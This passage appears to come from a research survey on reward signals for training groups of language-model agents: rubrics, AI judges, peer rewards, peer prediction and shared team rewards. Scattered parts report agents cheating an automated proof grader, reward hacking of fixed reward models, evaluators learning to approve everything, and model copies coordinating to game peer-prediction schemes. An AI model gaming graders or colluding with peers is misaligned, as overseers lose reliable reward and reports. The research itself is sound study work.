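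Zhang and colleagues tested such mixtures in four small games, keeping the total amount of data in each game constant. They used simulated preferences computed from the game scores. The table shows results for Overcooked, in which two agents work in a shared kitchen, and Reference, in which each agent has to find a landmark that only the other agent knows at the start. Higher numbers are better.

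| Episodes in the data | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams only | 3.4 | −29.0 |
| Expert teams and random play | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| The same, plus expert teams with one weaker member | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| The same, plus teams of beginners | 238.9 | −18.9 |

The Overcooked result matches the theory. In Reference, though, all of the benefit came from random play and none from the one-agent deviations. The mixture made little difference in a third game, and in the fourth, a game of tag, expertise mattered more than variety. All four experiments used a training method designed for cooperative teams, with a frozen opponent in tag, so they don't test agents whose interests conflict. The finding about expert-only data probably generalizes best. A reward model trained only on good teamwork has little to compare it with, and in Reference its predictions became uninformative.

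Long episodes are also difficult because one label covers many steps. The reward model can fit the labels by assigning the whole reward to the last step, or by relying on a habit that expert teams show from their first moves. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by penalizing sudden jumps in predicted reward between neighbouring steps.

Later theory suggests that datasets covering fewer kinds of joint behaviour are also more vulnerable to tampering. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let an attacker alter a fraction ε of the labeled episodes. If the data cover every kind of joint behaviour, their bound on the Nash gap grows roughly in proportion to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and its one-agent deviations, the bound grows with the square root of ε. With 1% of the data altered, these terms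 are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants that also grow with the number of agents. This is a worry for anyone who trains on logs partly produced by other companies' agents. Nika and colleagues describe research on multi-agent RLHF as still "remarkably limited".

### What a rater has to believe about the other agents

Suppose agent A saves an hour by skipping its own tests and passes its code to agent B for review. The code has a bug 30% of the time, and a bug that B misses takes ten hours to fix. If B catches 90% of bugs, fixing the missed ones takes 0.3 hours on average, so A was right to skip the tests. If B catches only half, it takes 1.5 hours, which is more than A saved. Two raters could reasonably give the same transcript opposite labels because they disagree about how reliable B is. Seeing the joint episode is of limited help because it shows whether B caught the bug this time, but not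 how often B will.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied the single-agent version of this problem in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so a rater who overestimates the car may teach it to take the cliff road, where it could drive off the edge. In a simulated grid with cliffs, they varied the agent's clumsiness and how clumsy the rater assumed it was. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four levels of clumsiness. At the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, assuming perfect control scored 3.1 and the correct assumption scored 1.5.

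They then ran a study in which people compared 15 pairs of driving videos. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

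So raters' beliefs about an agent can shift their labels, at least somewhat. The study involved one car, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a group. The problem may be worse for a group, because the rater needs a belief about every agent that could ruin a good move or make up for a bad one, and those agents may also change during training. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative, unfiltered examples of the current policy's behavior and updating them during training. For a group, the examples would have to show the agents working together, because B's record of reviewing human code is weak evidence of how it reviews A's code.

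### Rubrics that agents can read

Nobody is going to compare two 12-hour episodes in which 80 agents opened hundreds of pull requests. One way around this is to ask people what they want before the work starts and turn the answers into a checklist. Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, trained a manager agent to do this. It asks the person who commissioned the work (the stakeholder) a few questions, then writes a rubric of about twelve criteria. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and a check νⱼ that returns a value between 0 and 1. The score of a piece of work is the weighted sum:

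score = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + … + wₘνₘ

For instance, a rubric for a market report might give a weight of 0.25 to the right file format, 0.45 to figures that match their sources and 0.30 to clarity. A draft that scores 1 on format, 0.8 on figures and 0.5 on clarity gets a total of 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.76. A stakeholder who cares more about clarity can change the weights directly, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model. The worker agents read the rubric as part of their instructions, so their model parameters don't change.

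The manager first learned to imitate sample dialogues and rubrics, then trained by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. For each task, the manager wrote several rubrics, and a worker produced an output under each one. The manager's reward was the stakeholder's score for the output, minus penalties for expensive checks and for bothering the stakeholder. The penalty was 0.25 for one hard question and 0.5 for three.

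The tasks came from GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work with documents and spreadsheets. Experts had written a reference rubric for each, and these stood in for the stakeholder's true wishes. On 44 tasks held out from training, the average scores were:

| Rubric given to the worker | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| From the manager after imitation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
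| From the manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The experts' own | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Most of the benefit came from choosing among attempts. The manager gained nothing from having eight attempts when it had no rubric, but a learned rubric closed about 70% of the gap to the experts' rubric. Reinforcement learning improved how faithfully the rubrics ranked work in legal and communication tasks but slightly worsened it in operational ones.

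The stakeholder was simulated, and each manager directed only one worker, so *ARCANE* is evidence about passing on a person's wishes more than about coordinating a group. The rubrics also graded finished files. A developer could add a criterion such as "no agent deletes another's work without asking", but checking it would require seeing the agents' messages and actions. The workers also had no say, and Masters and colleagues leave it to future work to let them report that two criteria conflict. The three Claude agents with incompatible instructions needed to report that kind of conflict.

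### Written principles for exchanges nobody reads

A rubric covers one task, but developers also write descriptions of how a model should behave in general, which they can use to create and grade training data. This lets people's written judgments apply to exchanges that no person will ever see. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training.

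Its most useful distinction for dealings between agents is between principals and everyone else. Principals are those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, such as the business that deploys it and the user. Claude should also weigh the interests of third parties, but it does not act for them. By this definition, when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, the seller's agent is not its principal and the seller is a third party. The honesty rule covers more than principals. Askell and colleagues want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", which, taken literally, includes another company's agent.

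One reason given for the rule is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an unusually repeated game, where one lie can damage trust later. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this reason applies between agents only if the other agent can recognise Claude and remember what it did.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority, so a model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. In agent work, the model should also fill in missing details while keeping side effects under control. The chain of command determines whom an agent obeys, but doesn't by itself determine how it should treat a counterpart it has no duty to obey, and much of the trouble between agents involves such counterparts.

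Principles also help only to the extent that training instils them. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution, and that the text does not fully fit some of its specialised models. An honesty rule should prevent conduct like that of the Rust agent, which looked for a contest it could win while seeming neutral. Nobody would normally have labeled that episode, so a person or an automated system has to check transcripts against the principles, and those checkers may be unreliable too.

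### When most evaluators are wrong

Using many evaluators is the usual defence against unreliable ones, but it assumes that their errors cancel. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) analyses what happens when the errors are in the same direction. It models each evaluator's feedback as the true reward plus a systematic bias plus noise, so averaging removes the noise but not the bias.

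In one of Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations, an agent crosses a grid containing a goal, some lava and a piece of "candy" whose true value is −0.1. Eight in ten evaluators report that the candy is worth +10, so its average rating is about 8. Taking the median doesn't help, because most of the evaluators are biased. A standard statistical method that infers each evaluator's reliability from its agreement with the others did very well when 20% were biased but collapsed at 60%, because it then treated agreement with the biased majority as a sign of reliability. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that learning well makes this worse, because an agent that masters the biased feedback ends up choosing the wrong option nearly every time, so its true losses grow in proportion to the number of decisions. They call this permanent separation of the learned objective from the real one "objective decoupling".

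The proposed remedy is to test evaluators against a few facts that the agent can check for itself. At random moments, the agent compares each evaluator's report with the known value and multiplies that evaluator's weight by e^(−η × error), where η sets how strongly errors reduce the weight. If biased evaluators hold 80% of the weight and miss each check by 2 points, the honest ones are exactly right, and η is 0.5, the biased share falls to 60% after one check, 35% after two and 17% after three. In the simulations, this method recovered good behaviour even with 80% of evaluators biased, and it had almost no downside when all of them were honest.

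The method depends on liars also lying about things that someone can check. In the grid, the known fact is about the lava, and the checks expose the biased evaluators because those evaluators call it nearly harmless. If they had told the truth about the lava and lied only about the candy, the checks would have found nothing. The proof that strategic liars lose their influence excludes this case by assuming that the known values are an unbiased, if noisy, measure of the true reward. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that people have to write the checks by hand. For agents, some checks are easy to write, such as whether a file survived or a payment arrived, but a check for whether a negotiation was fair is not.

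The evaluators in these tests were simple simulated rules. But a majority of AI evaluators could plausibly be biased too, since ten copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes.

### Agents that represent different people

All of this assumes that there is a right answer against which evaluators can be judged. When agents act for different people, the majority's ratings can be sincere and accurate and still be a poor guide to what the group should do. If two buyers and a seller rate a deal, the buyers will outvote the seller on price every time. Checking the ratings against known facts won't expose a bias, because the ratings aren't biased. *ARCANE* also assumes a single stakeholder with consistent preferences.

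Preference data alone cannot show that adding up everyone's scores is fair. Suppose two colleagues' agents are scheduling a meeting. In repeated comparisons, one colleague picks 9 a.m. over 4 p.m. 88% of the time, and the other picks 4 p.m. 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into score gaps of two points and one point, so the sum favours 9 a.m. But the percentages measure how consistently each person chooses, not how much the choice matters to them. The second colleague may care more about the time, because they have to collect a child at ten, and still have the smaller gap because they answer surveys carelessly.

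The alternative is for each agent to serve its own principal while giving some weight to the other side's interests, as the constitution's treatment of third parties suggests. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much weight cooperation would require. Suppose agent A values B's payoff at w times its own. If B cooperates, A gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates when w is at least two thirds. If B defects, A gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so it cooperates when w is at least one quarter. An agent that gives the other user's interests half the weight of its own user's would therefore still defect against a partner that cooperates.

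Choosing w means deciding what agents owe to people they don't work for, so comparing episodes can't determine the right value. The agents' users are poorly suited to make this decision, because each would do best if their own agent gave the other side no weight and the other side's agent gave that user a lot.

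## AI judges and peer agents as the source of reward

Once a developer has decided what agents owe to other people, an AI model can apply that decision to millions of exchanges, more than people could review by hand. The model can be a judge outside the exchange or a peer that trains alongside the agent it rewards.

### RLAIF step by step

In RLAIF, an AI model's preference judgments follow a constitution that people wrote. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the model in training the generator and the model that gives the feedback the evaluator. For an agent that negotiates purchases, the procedure might go like this:

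1. People write the principles, such as "get a good price, but don't deceive the other side".
2. The generator writes two replies at the same point in a negotiation. Reply A asks for a discount on a large order, and reply B invents a rival offer.
3. The evaluator reads the principles, the conversation and both replies, then picks the better one. The developer can also record how likely each verdict was, say 80% for A. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second, so it helps to ask again with the order swapped.
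4. The developer turns verdicts into rewards. One way is to fit a reward model to many of them with the Bradley-Terry formula, under which an 80% preference means a score gap of 1.39. Another is to use the judge's grade directly.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the generator's weights so that replies like A become more likely.

People still write the principles and choose the tasks and the evaluator. The evaluator also learned from human text, and usually from human preference data. According to Dung and Mai, the method has worked even when the generator and evaluator came from the same starting model. That is convenient, but such a pair may also share blind spots. (A judge can also grade each agent's steps separately, which is a way of dividing credit.)

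### Do judges favour their own answers?

In tests on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out. They collected answers to 100 questions from each of 20 models, had two other models grade them, and treated answers as equally good if their grades differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model picked its own answer from an equal pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include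 its own answers. More capable models were often no fairer, and sometimes less fair. Asking judges to compare answers on one dimension at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for much of the earlier evidence that AI judges favor their own answers. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is right, so it may vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random. When the researchers replaced that answer with another model's equally wrong one, the judges often voted for that too. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated. Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. On one test of open-ended answers, it was about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models, 4.9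 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

A generator learns a bad answer whether the judge rewarded it out of favouritism or confusion, but the two causes need different remedies. A developer can deal with favouritism by never letting a model judge its own work, but this doesn't correct mistakes that the judge and generator share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models. A generator that has overtaken its judge would therefore lose reward for some of its best answers.

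### Why more judges help less than expected

An obvious way to reduce judging errors is to take the majority vote of a panel. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the second and third judges add cost without improving accuracy.

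Real panels are uncomfortably close to the second case. A standard formula converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. If every further judge were equally correlated with the rest, an unlimited panel would be equivalent to 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

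Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found much the same with 32 models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. By a similar measure, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. They also searched for better panels of five or seven judges. They started with the most accurate individual judges and replaced one or two of the top six with models ranked 15th or lower. This made the panels more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the strong judges they removed had mostly duplicated one another's judgments.

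Using a different kind of model as a judge may not avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that errors were correlated across the two kinds. Developers also cannot rely on disagreement between models to reveal errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models which consistently make the same error will not contradict each other.

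### When agents learn to fool the judge

An accurate judge may become inaccurate once agents train against it. *Cooper* (2025) reports that a fixed reward model is vulnerable to reward hacking, and that updating it during training counters this. Its method combined rule-based and learned rewards and did better than either alone, but it needed an outside language model to help update the reward model.

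Groups add a complication because agents can see one another's tricks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a swarm of Google DeepMind mathematics agents in which some found a way to get bad proofs past an automated grader. Most agents (62%) never noticed. 24% refused to cheat and took steps such as warning the others, filing bug reports or proposing patches. But some agents saw the cheats' proofs accepted and concluded that the penalty threatened in their own prompts was a bluff. The faulty grader also made honesty less rewarding. Solved problems left the shared pool, so honest agents wasted computing power while the cheats climbed the leaderboard.

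### Co-RL: rewards from another model's answers

Developers can also do without a judge and reward each of a model's answers for matching the majority of its own attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem whose answer is 9, and gets 7, 7, 7 and 9. The majority answer is 7, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Under GRPO, the advantages are about +0.58 for each wrong attempt and −1.73 for the right one. Training therefore pushes hardest against the only correct attempt, and the majority for 7 is likely to grow in the next vote.

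Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, take the vote from a different model. Two models with separate weights each make K attempts at the same unlabeled question (K was 12 for language models). The reward for each attempt is:

r = 1 if its answer equals the most common answer among the other model's K attempts, and 0 otherwise

Each model then updates with GRPO. The models never exchange messages, and neither has access to the true answer. With three models, each takes its reward from the next one in a ring. In the example above, a peer whose majority answer is 9 would reverse the signs, giving the correct attempt +1.73. If the peer's majority answer were also 7, the original problem would remain.

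The experiments paired Qwen models with Llama models of similar size and trained them on mathematics problems. In the version shown here, one model in each pair also trained on reworded questions. The figures are average percentage scores on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science.

| Model | Untrained | Rewarded by its own vote | Co-RL | Rewarded by true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
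| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The gains over the untrained models range from 3.0 to 7.9 points. Oddly, Co-RL beat training on true answers. This is fairly easy to explain for Qwen2.5-7B, because Co-RL's lead came mostly from one science test and training on true answers did better on all three mathematics tests. The result is harder to explain for Qwen2.5-3B, since Co-RL matched or beat training on true answers in mathematics too.

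Yang and colleagues also work out when two models will correct each other. In a simplified version of the training, a model that learns from its own vote ends up always right on a given question if its probability of answering correctly starts above one half, and always wrong if it starts below. Two models that learn from each other both end up right if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1, and both wrong if the sum is less than 1. So a model that starts at 0.9 will correct one that starts at 0.2. But if they start at 0.6 and 0.3, both end up wrong, even though the first would have ended up right by itself.

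A peer is most useful if it tends to be right where the learner is wrong. Before training, exactly one model in a pair was right on 29–31% of problems when the two came from different families, and on 19–25% when they were the same model. By the end of training, the majority answers of same-family pairs agreed 79.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for pairs from different families given reworded questions. Across twelve runs, those with lower agreement tended to have larger gains over self-voting (a correlation of 0.88).

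A model can learn from a weaker peer. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.4% to 57.4% when it trained alongside the 3B version, but only to 55.8% when the 3B version was a fixed teacher. Training together apparently helped more because the teacher improved too.

Self-voting also tended to collapse in long runs. Training reinforced wrong majority answers, and by the end the self-voting models scored about 22 points lower than the Co-RL models on one mathematics test. Models trained with two other methods, which reward a model for its own confidence, drifted into writing excessively long answers. Co-RL stayed stable in these runs, though its theory allows a pair of models to get stuck on a shared error. Co-RL also needs short final answers that a program can compare, so it has no obvious way to reward a negotiation or a report.

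### CoMAS: rewards from a discussion

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, take rewards from an argument between agents, which could in principle work for open-ended tasks. One agent proposes a solution, a second looks for flaws in it, and a third reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. The system draws the agent for each role at random from the group. A score of τ pays the solver (τ − 1)/2 and the evaluator (3 − τ)/2:

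| Score | What it means | Solver's reward | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and the criticism is wrong or unhelpful | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The solution is mostly correct, with minor flaws that the criticism found | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The criticism found a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The scorer gets 0 for a readable score and −1 for an unreadable one. The solver's and evaluator's rewards always add up to 1, so they cannot both gain by being lenient with each other.

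Xue and colleagues trained four copies of a small Qwen model on 2,000 tasks. Working alone, the trained agents gained between 0.7 and 2.2 points on seven tests. The largest gain, 19.8 points, came when the agents solved school mathematics problems through conversation. Training raised the score in that format from 52.6% to 72.4%, still below the 84.0% that the untrained model scored without conversation.

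Two variants without the third agent are more informative. In both, the trained agents did worse than untrained ones. In one variant, evaluators voted on solutions and earned rewards for agreeing with one another. Rewards climbed towards the maximum as the agents learned to approve everything. Deployed agents that approve each other's work unchecked are a related problem. In the other variant, agents scored solutions with no criticism to read and became steadily harsher.

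The full method still doesn't reward the scorer for being right. If the scorer shares the solver's mistake, it gives a 3, and the evaluator that spotted the mistake gets no reward. This is more likely when all the agents are copies of one model, and a mixed pair of Qwen and Llama agents did better than a pair of copies. In the Co-RL team's comparison under CoMAS's test conditions, Co-RL averaged 63.0%, CoMAS 58.9% and the untrained model 56.9%.

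### Peer prediction

Co-RL rewards agreement alone, so two models that answered "7" to every question would receive the maximum reward. Peer prediction, an older idea from economics, is designed to reward only agreement that results from both agents having looked at the task. It doesn't require ground truth, but the agents' honest observations must be related.

A simple version, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013, compares two agents on one task that they share and on two tasks that have nothing to do with each other:

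score = 1 if A and B agree on the shared task (otherwise 0) − 1 if A's report on a second task equals B's report on a third (otherwise 0)

The second part subtracts the agreement that would have occurred anyway. Suppose two agents review code, half of which is flawed, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on a shared piece of code with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on unrelated pieces half the time, so honest reviewing earns an average of 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If both always report "safe", they agree on every piece, shared or unrelated, so each score is 1 − 1 = 0. Guessing at random earns an average of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

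The rule stops lazy agreement, but agents can still be rewarded for agreeing on the wrong thing. Suppose both agents report "flawed" whenever a file has an odd number of lines. They agree on every shared file and on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5, nearly three times what honest reviewers get. More generally, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in the classic form of peer prediction, honesty is one of many equilibria, and uninformative equilibria can yield at least as much reward.

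Qiu, Carroll and Allen brought the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). Their method uses an expert model to estimate how likely one agent's answer is, given another's, and scores answers by how much they help with that prediction. Honesty is then an equilibrium if all the models start from the same beliefs, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) has each response include a prediction of how the others will answer, and uses the accuracy of that prediction as part of the reward.

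### Using peer reports to control what agents do

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend peer prediction from reports to actions. They imagine a designer who knows neither the agents' goals nor their abilities. Each agent reports its "type" (its goals, abilities and beliefs) and then receives an instruction. One part of its reward depends on how well its reported type predicts the other agents' reports, and another part cancels its own stake in the outcome. Any departure from the instructions brings an unlimited penalty.

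Bergemann and colleagues prove that with at least two agents, this reward can make honesty and obedience optimal for each agent, for any set of instructions the agents are able to follow. The proof assumes that there are finitely many types of agent, each with different beliefs about the other agents, that the designer knows what each type believes, and that rewards can be as large as necessary. They treat the result as a benchmark, and it is hard to see how training could match it exactly. GRPO, for instance, rescales rewards within each group, which limits the size of any penalty.

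Their small example can be read as two agents monitoring a server. Half the time there is an attack, and both see a high reading. Otherwise one of them, at random, sees a low reading. The owner wants a shutdown only during attacks, but each agent always prefers one. The first part of the reward, before scaling, is:

| | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Report high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
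| **Report low** | 1 | −1 |

An agent with a high reading knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other reading is also high. If the other agent is honest, it expects 5/9 from reporting high and 1/3 from reporting low. An agent with a low reading knows the other reading is high, so it gets 1 from reporting low and 7/9 from reporting high. Honest reporting earns more in both cases, and the server shuts down exactly when it should.

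The proof covers only one agent deviating at a time, not agents that coordinate. If both agents always report high, each earns 7/9, more than the average of 2/3 for honest reporting, and the server shuts down every time. Two independent agents would find this agreement hard to keep, because either could earn 1 by switching to low. But two copies of one model that always make the same choice would earn more by always reporting high than by reporting honestly.

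In the same preprint, Bergemann and colleagues study a weak judge that sets a stronger agent's rewards. If the judge can choose any reward, it completely replaces the agent's bias with its own. They show that a carefully limited menu of rewards can prevent this, provided the designer knows the largest bias the judge could have.

They also find that penalising disagreement can work very well when agents have opposite biases. Suppose one agent wants to overstate an estimate by 10 and another wants to understate it by 10. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between its estimate and its preferred figure, plus 4.5 times the squared gap between the two estimates. The agents then settle on figures that are only 1 too high and 1 too low, and a larger penalty reduces these errors further. However, the designer has to know that the biases are opposed. If both agents want to overstate by 10, they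 already agree, so the penalty is zero and both estimates stay 10 too high.

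## Giving a whole team the same reward

When a judge, a peer or an automatic check scores work that several agents produced, the simplest way to assign the reward is to give every agent the same score. The developer has several teams attempt the same task, scores each team's result, and calculates one advantage per team, as GRPO does for single attempts. Training then applies that advantage to every word the team's members wrote, including the words of a member who contributed nothing. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) note in *Avalon-M1* that most earlier researchers studying cooperating agents considered this signal too weak for each agent and added ways to estimate individual contributions. Their own system, and a much smaller one built by other researchers, show what a shared reward can achieve without those estimates.

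### Four agents sort four numbers

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from a company that hosts open AI models, trains a team on a task from *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, each receive one number between 1 and 99. The team has to return all four in ascending order and keep any duplicates, so 5, 26, 5 and 78 should become 5, 5, 26, 78. It succeeds if any member submits the right list. The agents can share their numbers only by sending messages, and they get no reward for the messages themselves.

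The team's reward is:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent submits the correct list and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance receives a reward of 0.875. A failed team receives 0 however many tokens it used, because penalizing token use would reward a failing team for giving up early.

Jha and colleagues score a team by its best answer, not by the sum or average of its members' scores. A sum would give larger teams higher scores just for having more members. With an average, every member's answer would count, so the agents might each work alone and then debate until they agreed.

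In each update, eight teams attempt the same problem. Suppose six fail, one succeeds with a quarter of its tokens and one succeeds with half. Under the formula in *s³*, the two successful teams get advantages of about +1.8 and +1.7, and each failed team gets −0.6, so getting the answer matters far more than saving tokens. Once the teams are good, all eight might succeed, seven of them with 20% of their tokens and one with 60%. Their rewards are then 0.95 and 0.85. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +0.4 and −2.6, so training mainly discourages wasting tokens.

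智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese press report on the exercise, gives the results of a run with 75 updates:

| Average per team attempt | First five updates | Last five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6.6% | 82.3% |
| Tokens written | 12,827 | 8,026 |
| Messages sent | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Messages sent to the whole team | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The agents sent more messages but wrote less overall. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. Retrying would have been a poor substitute for training, because early on, eight attempts at a problem produced at least one success only 37.5% of the time and used about 13 times as many tokens as one attempt by the trained team. A shorter version of the tutorial takes about five hours on two graphics processors and costs roughly $50.

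A shared advantage will sometimes reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose agent D never sends its number, but reads the other three and submits the correct list. The team earns its reward, and training makes D's silence more likely along with everyone else's messages. But D was the only agent that could have answered, and if two agents stay silent, nobody can. Silence will therefore be more common in failed teams than in successful ones, so over many attempts training will discourage it. Training won't consistently encourage or discourage behaviour that is equally common in both.

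### What happens when each agent earns its own reward

Jha and colleagues also trained teams in which an agent earned a reward only when it submitted a correct list itself. After 200 updates, these teams succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 93% for teams with a shared reward. Teams trained to imitate successful attempts reached 35%.

The failure resembles the prisoner's dilemma. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so sending it uses tokens and brings the sender no reward. When agents were rewarded individually, more and more of them read their messages before sending anything, and many eventually stopped sending. With a shared reward, an agent gains whenever a teammate can answer, so helping teammates no longer conflicts with its own interest.

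Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones in a second task, where agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Any agent could reach the exit alone, though reports from the others helped. The shared reward is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which kind of task the agents will face. Messages were useful in this task too. Without them, the success rate fell by 19 percentage points, partly because all the agents tended to try the first door on the list.

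Larger teams had more trouble exchanging information. If an agent has a 95% chance of receiving and correctly recording each teammate's message, it collects all of them 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. The sorting teams, trained in groups of four, still did useful work with eight members but struggled with sixteen. These results come from very small models and one training run per condition.

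### Avalon-M1 and collective rewards

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning used a shared reward to train Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, on tasks that lasted up to five hours. They call the method reinforcement learning from collective rewards.

An episode starts with one agent, the "CEO", which receives the task and a hiring limit of at most eight specialists. It chooses each specialist's role, writes the job description, and can hire or fire at any time. All the agents run on the same weights, so a "data engineer" and a "quantitative analyst" differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen. They work on shared files, post in channels on a message board, send each other direct messages, and can read the full record of any teammate's work.

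The environment attaches rewards to particular actions, such as a submission that passes more tests. Zarov and colleagues add up all the rewards that any agent in the organisation triggered:

R = sum over all agents and all their steps of the rewards received

They usually compare 16 attempts at the same task, and every token the organisation wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a reviewer finds a bug in an engineer's code and the engineer then submits a working version, the reviewer's message gets as much credit as the code, and so does an irrelevant memo from a third agent.

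The reward also includes smaller penalties for agents that make malformed tool calls or tool calls that cause errors, and for the organisation if it hires fewer specialists than its limit allows. Because of the hiring penalty, the size of Avalon's teams is weak evidence of whether specialists were useful to the model. The specialists' roles and working habits are better evidence, since the reward didn't specify those.

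A collective reward by itself gives agents no reason to work in parallel. An agent that does everything alone over two days earns as much as a team that finishes in an afternoon. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each attempt at a deadline and count only the reward earned by then. The deadline was two hours at the start of training and rose to just over five. Suppose one agent can get 100 tests passing per hour, while a team needs half an hour to plan and then gets 250 passing per hour. With a half-hour deadline the single agent leads 50 to 0, but with a two-hour deadline the team leads 375 to 200. The method suits tasks with measurable partial progress, such as tests passed or money earned in a simulated market. If a task gives a reward only for a finished answer, stopping early can leave the agents with nothing to learn from.

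Training lasted 200 steps and covered about 30,500 tasks in 147 environments. A fifth of the attempts used a single agent. The average score across all team sizes on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

### Is it the teamwork or the extra computing?

An organisation of nine agents writes far more than one agent, so it could score higher even if cooperation didn't help. Zarov and colleagues tested two alternatives that use comparable resources. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and the same model then read their work and chose one answer. The table gives percentage scores on some of the benchmarks.

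| Benchmark | One agent | Up to eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (searching for facts) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard (coding) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
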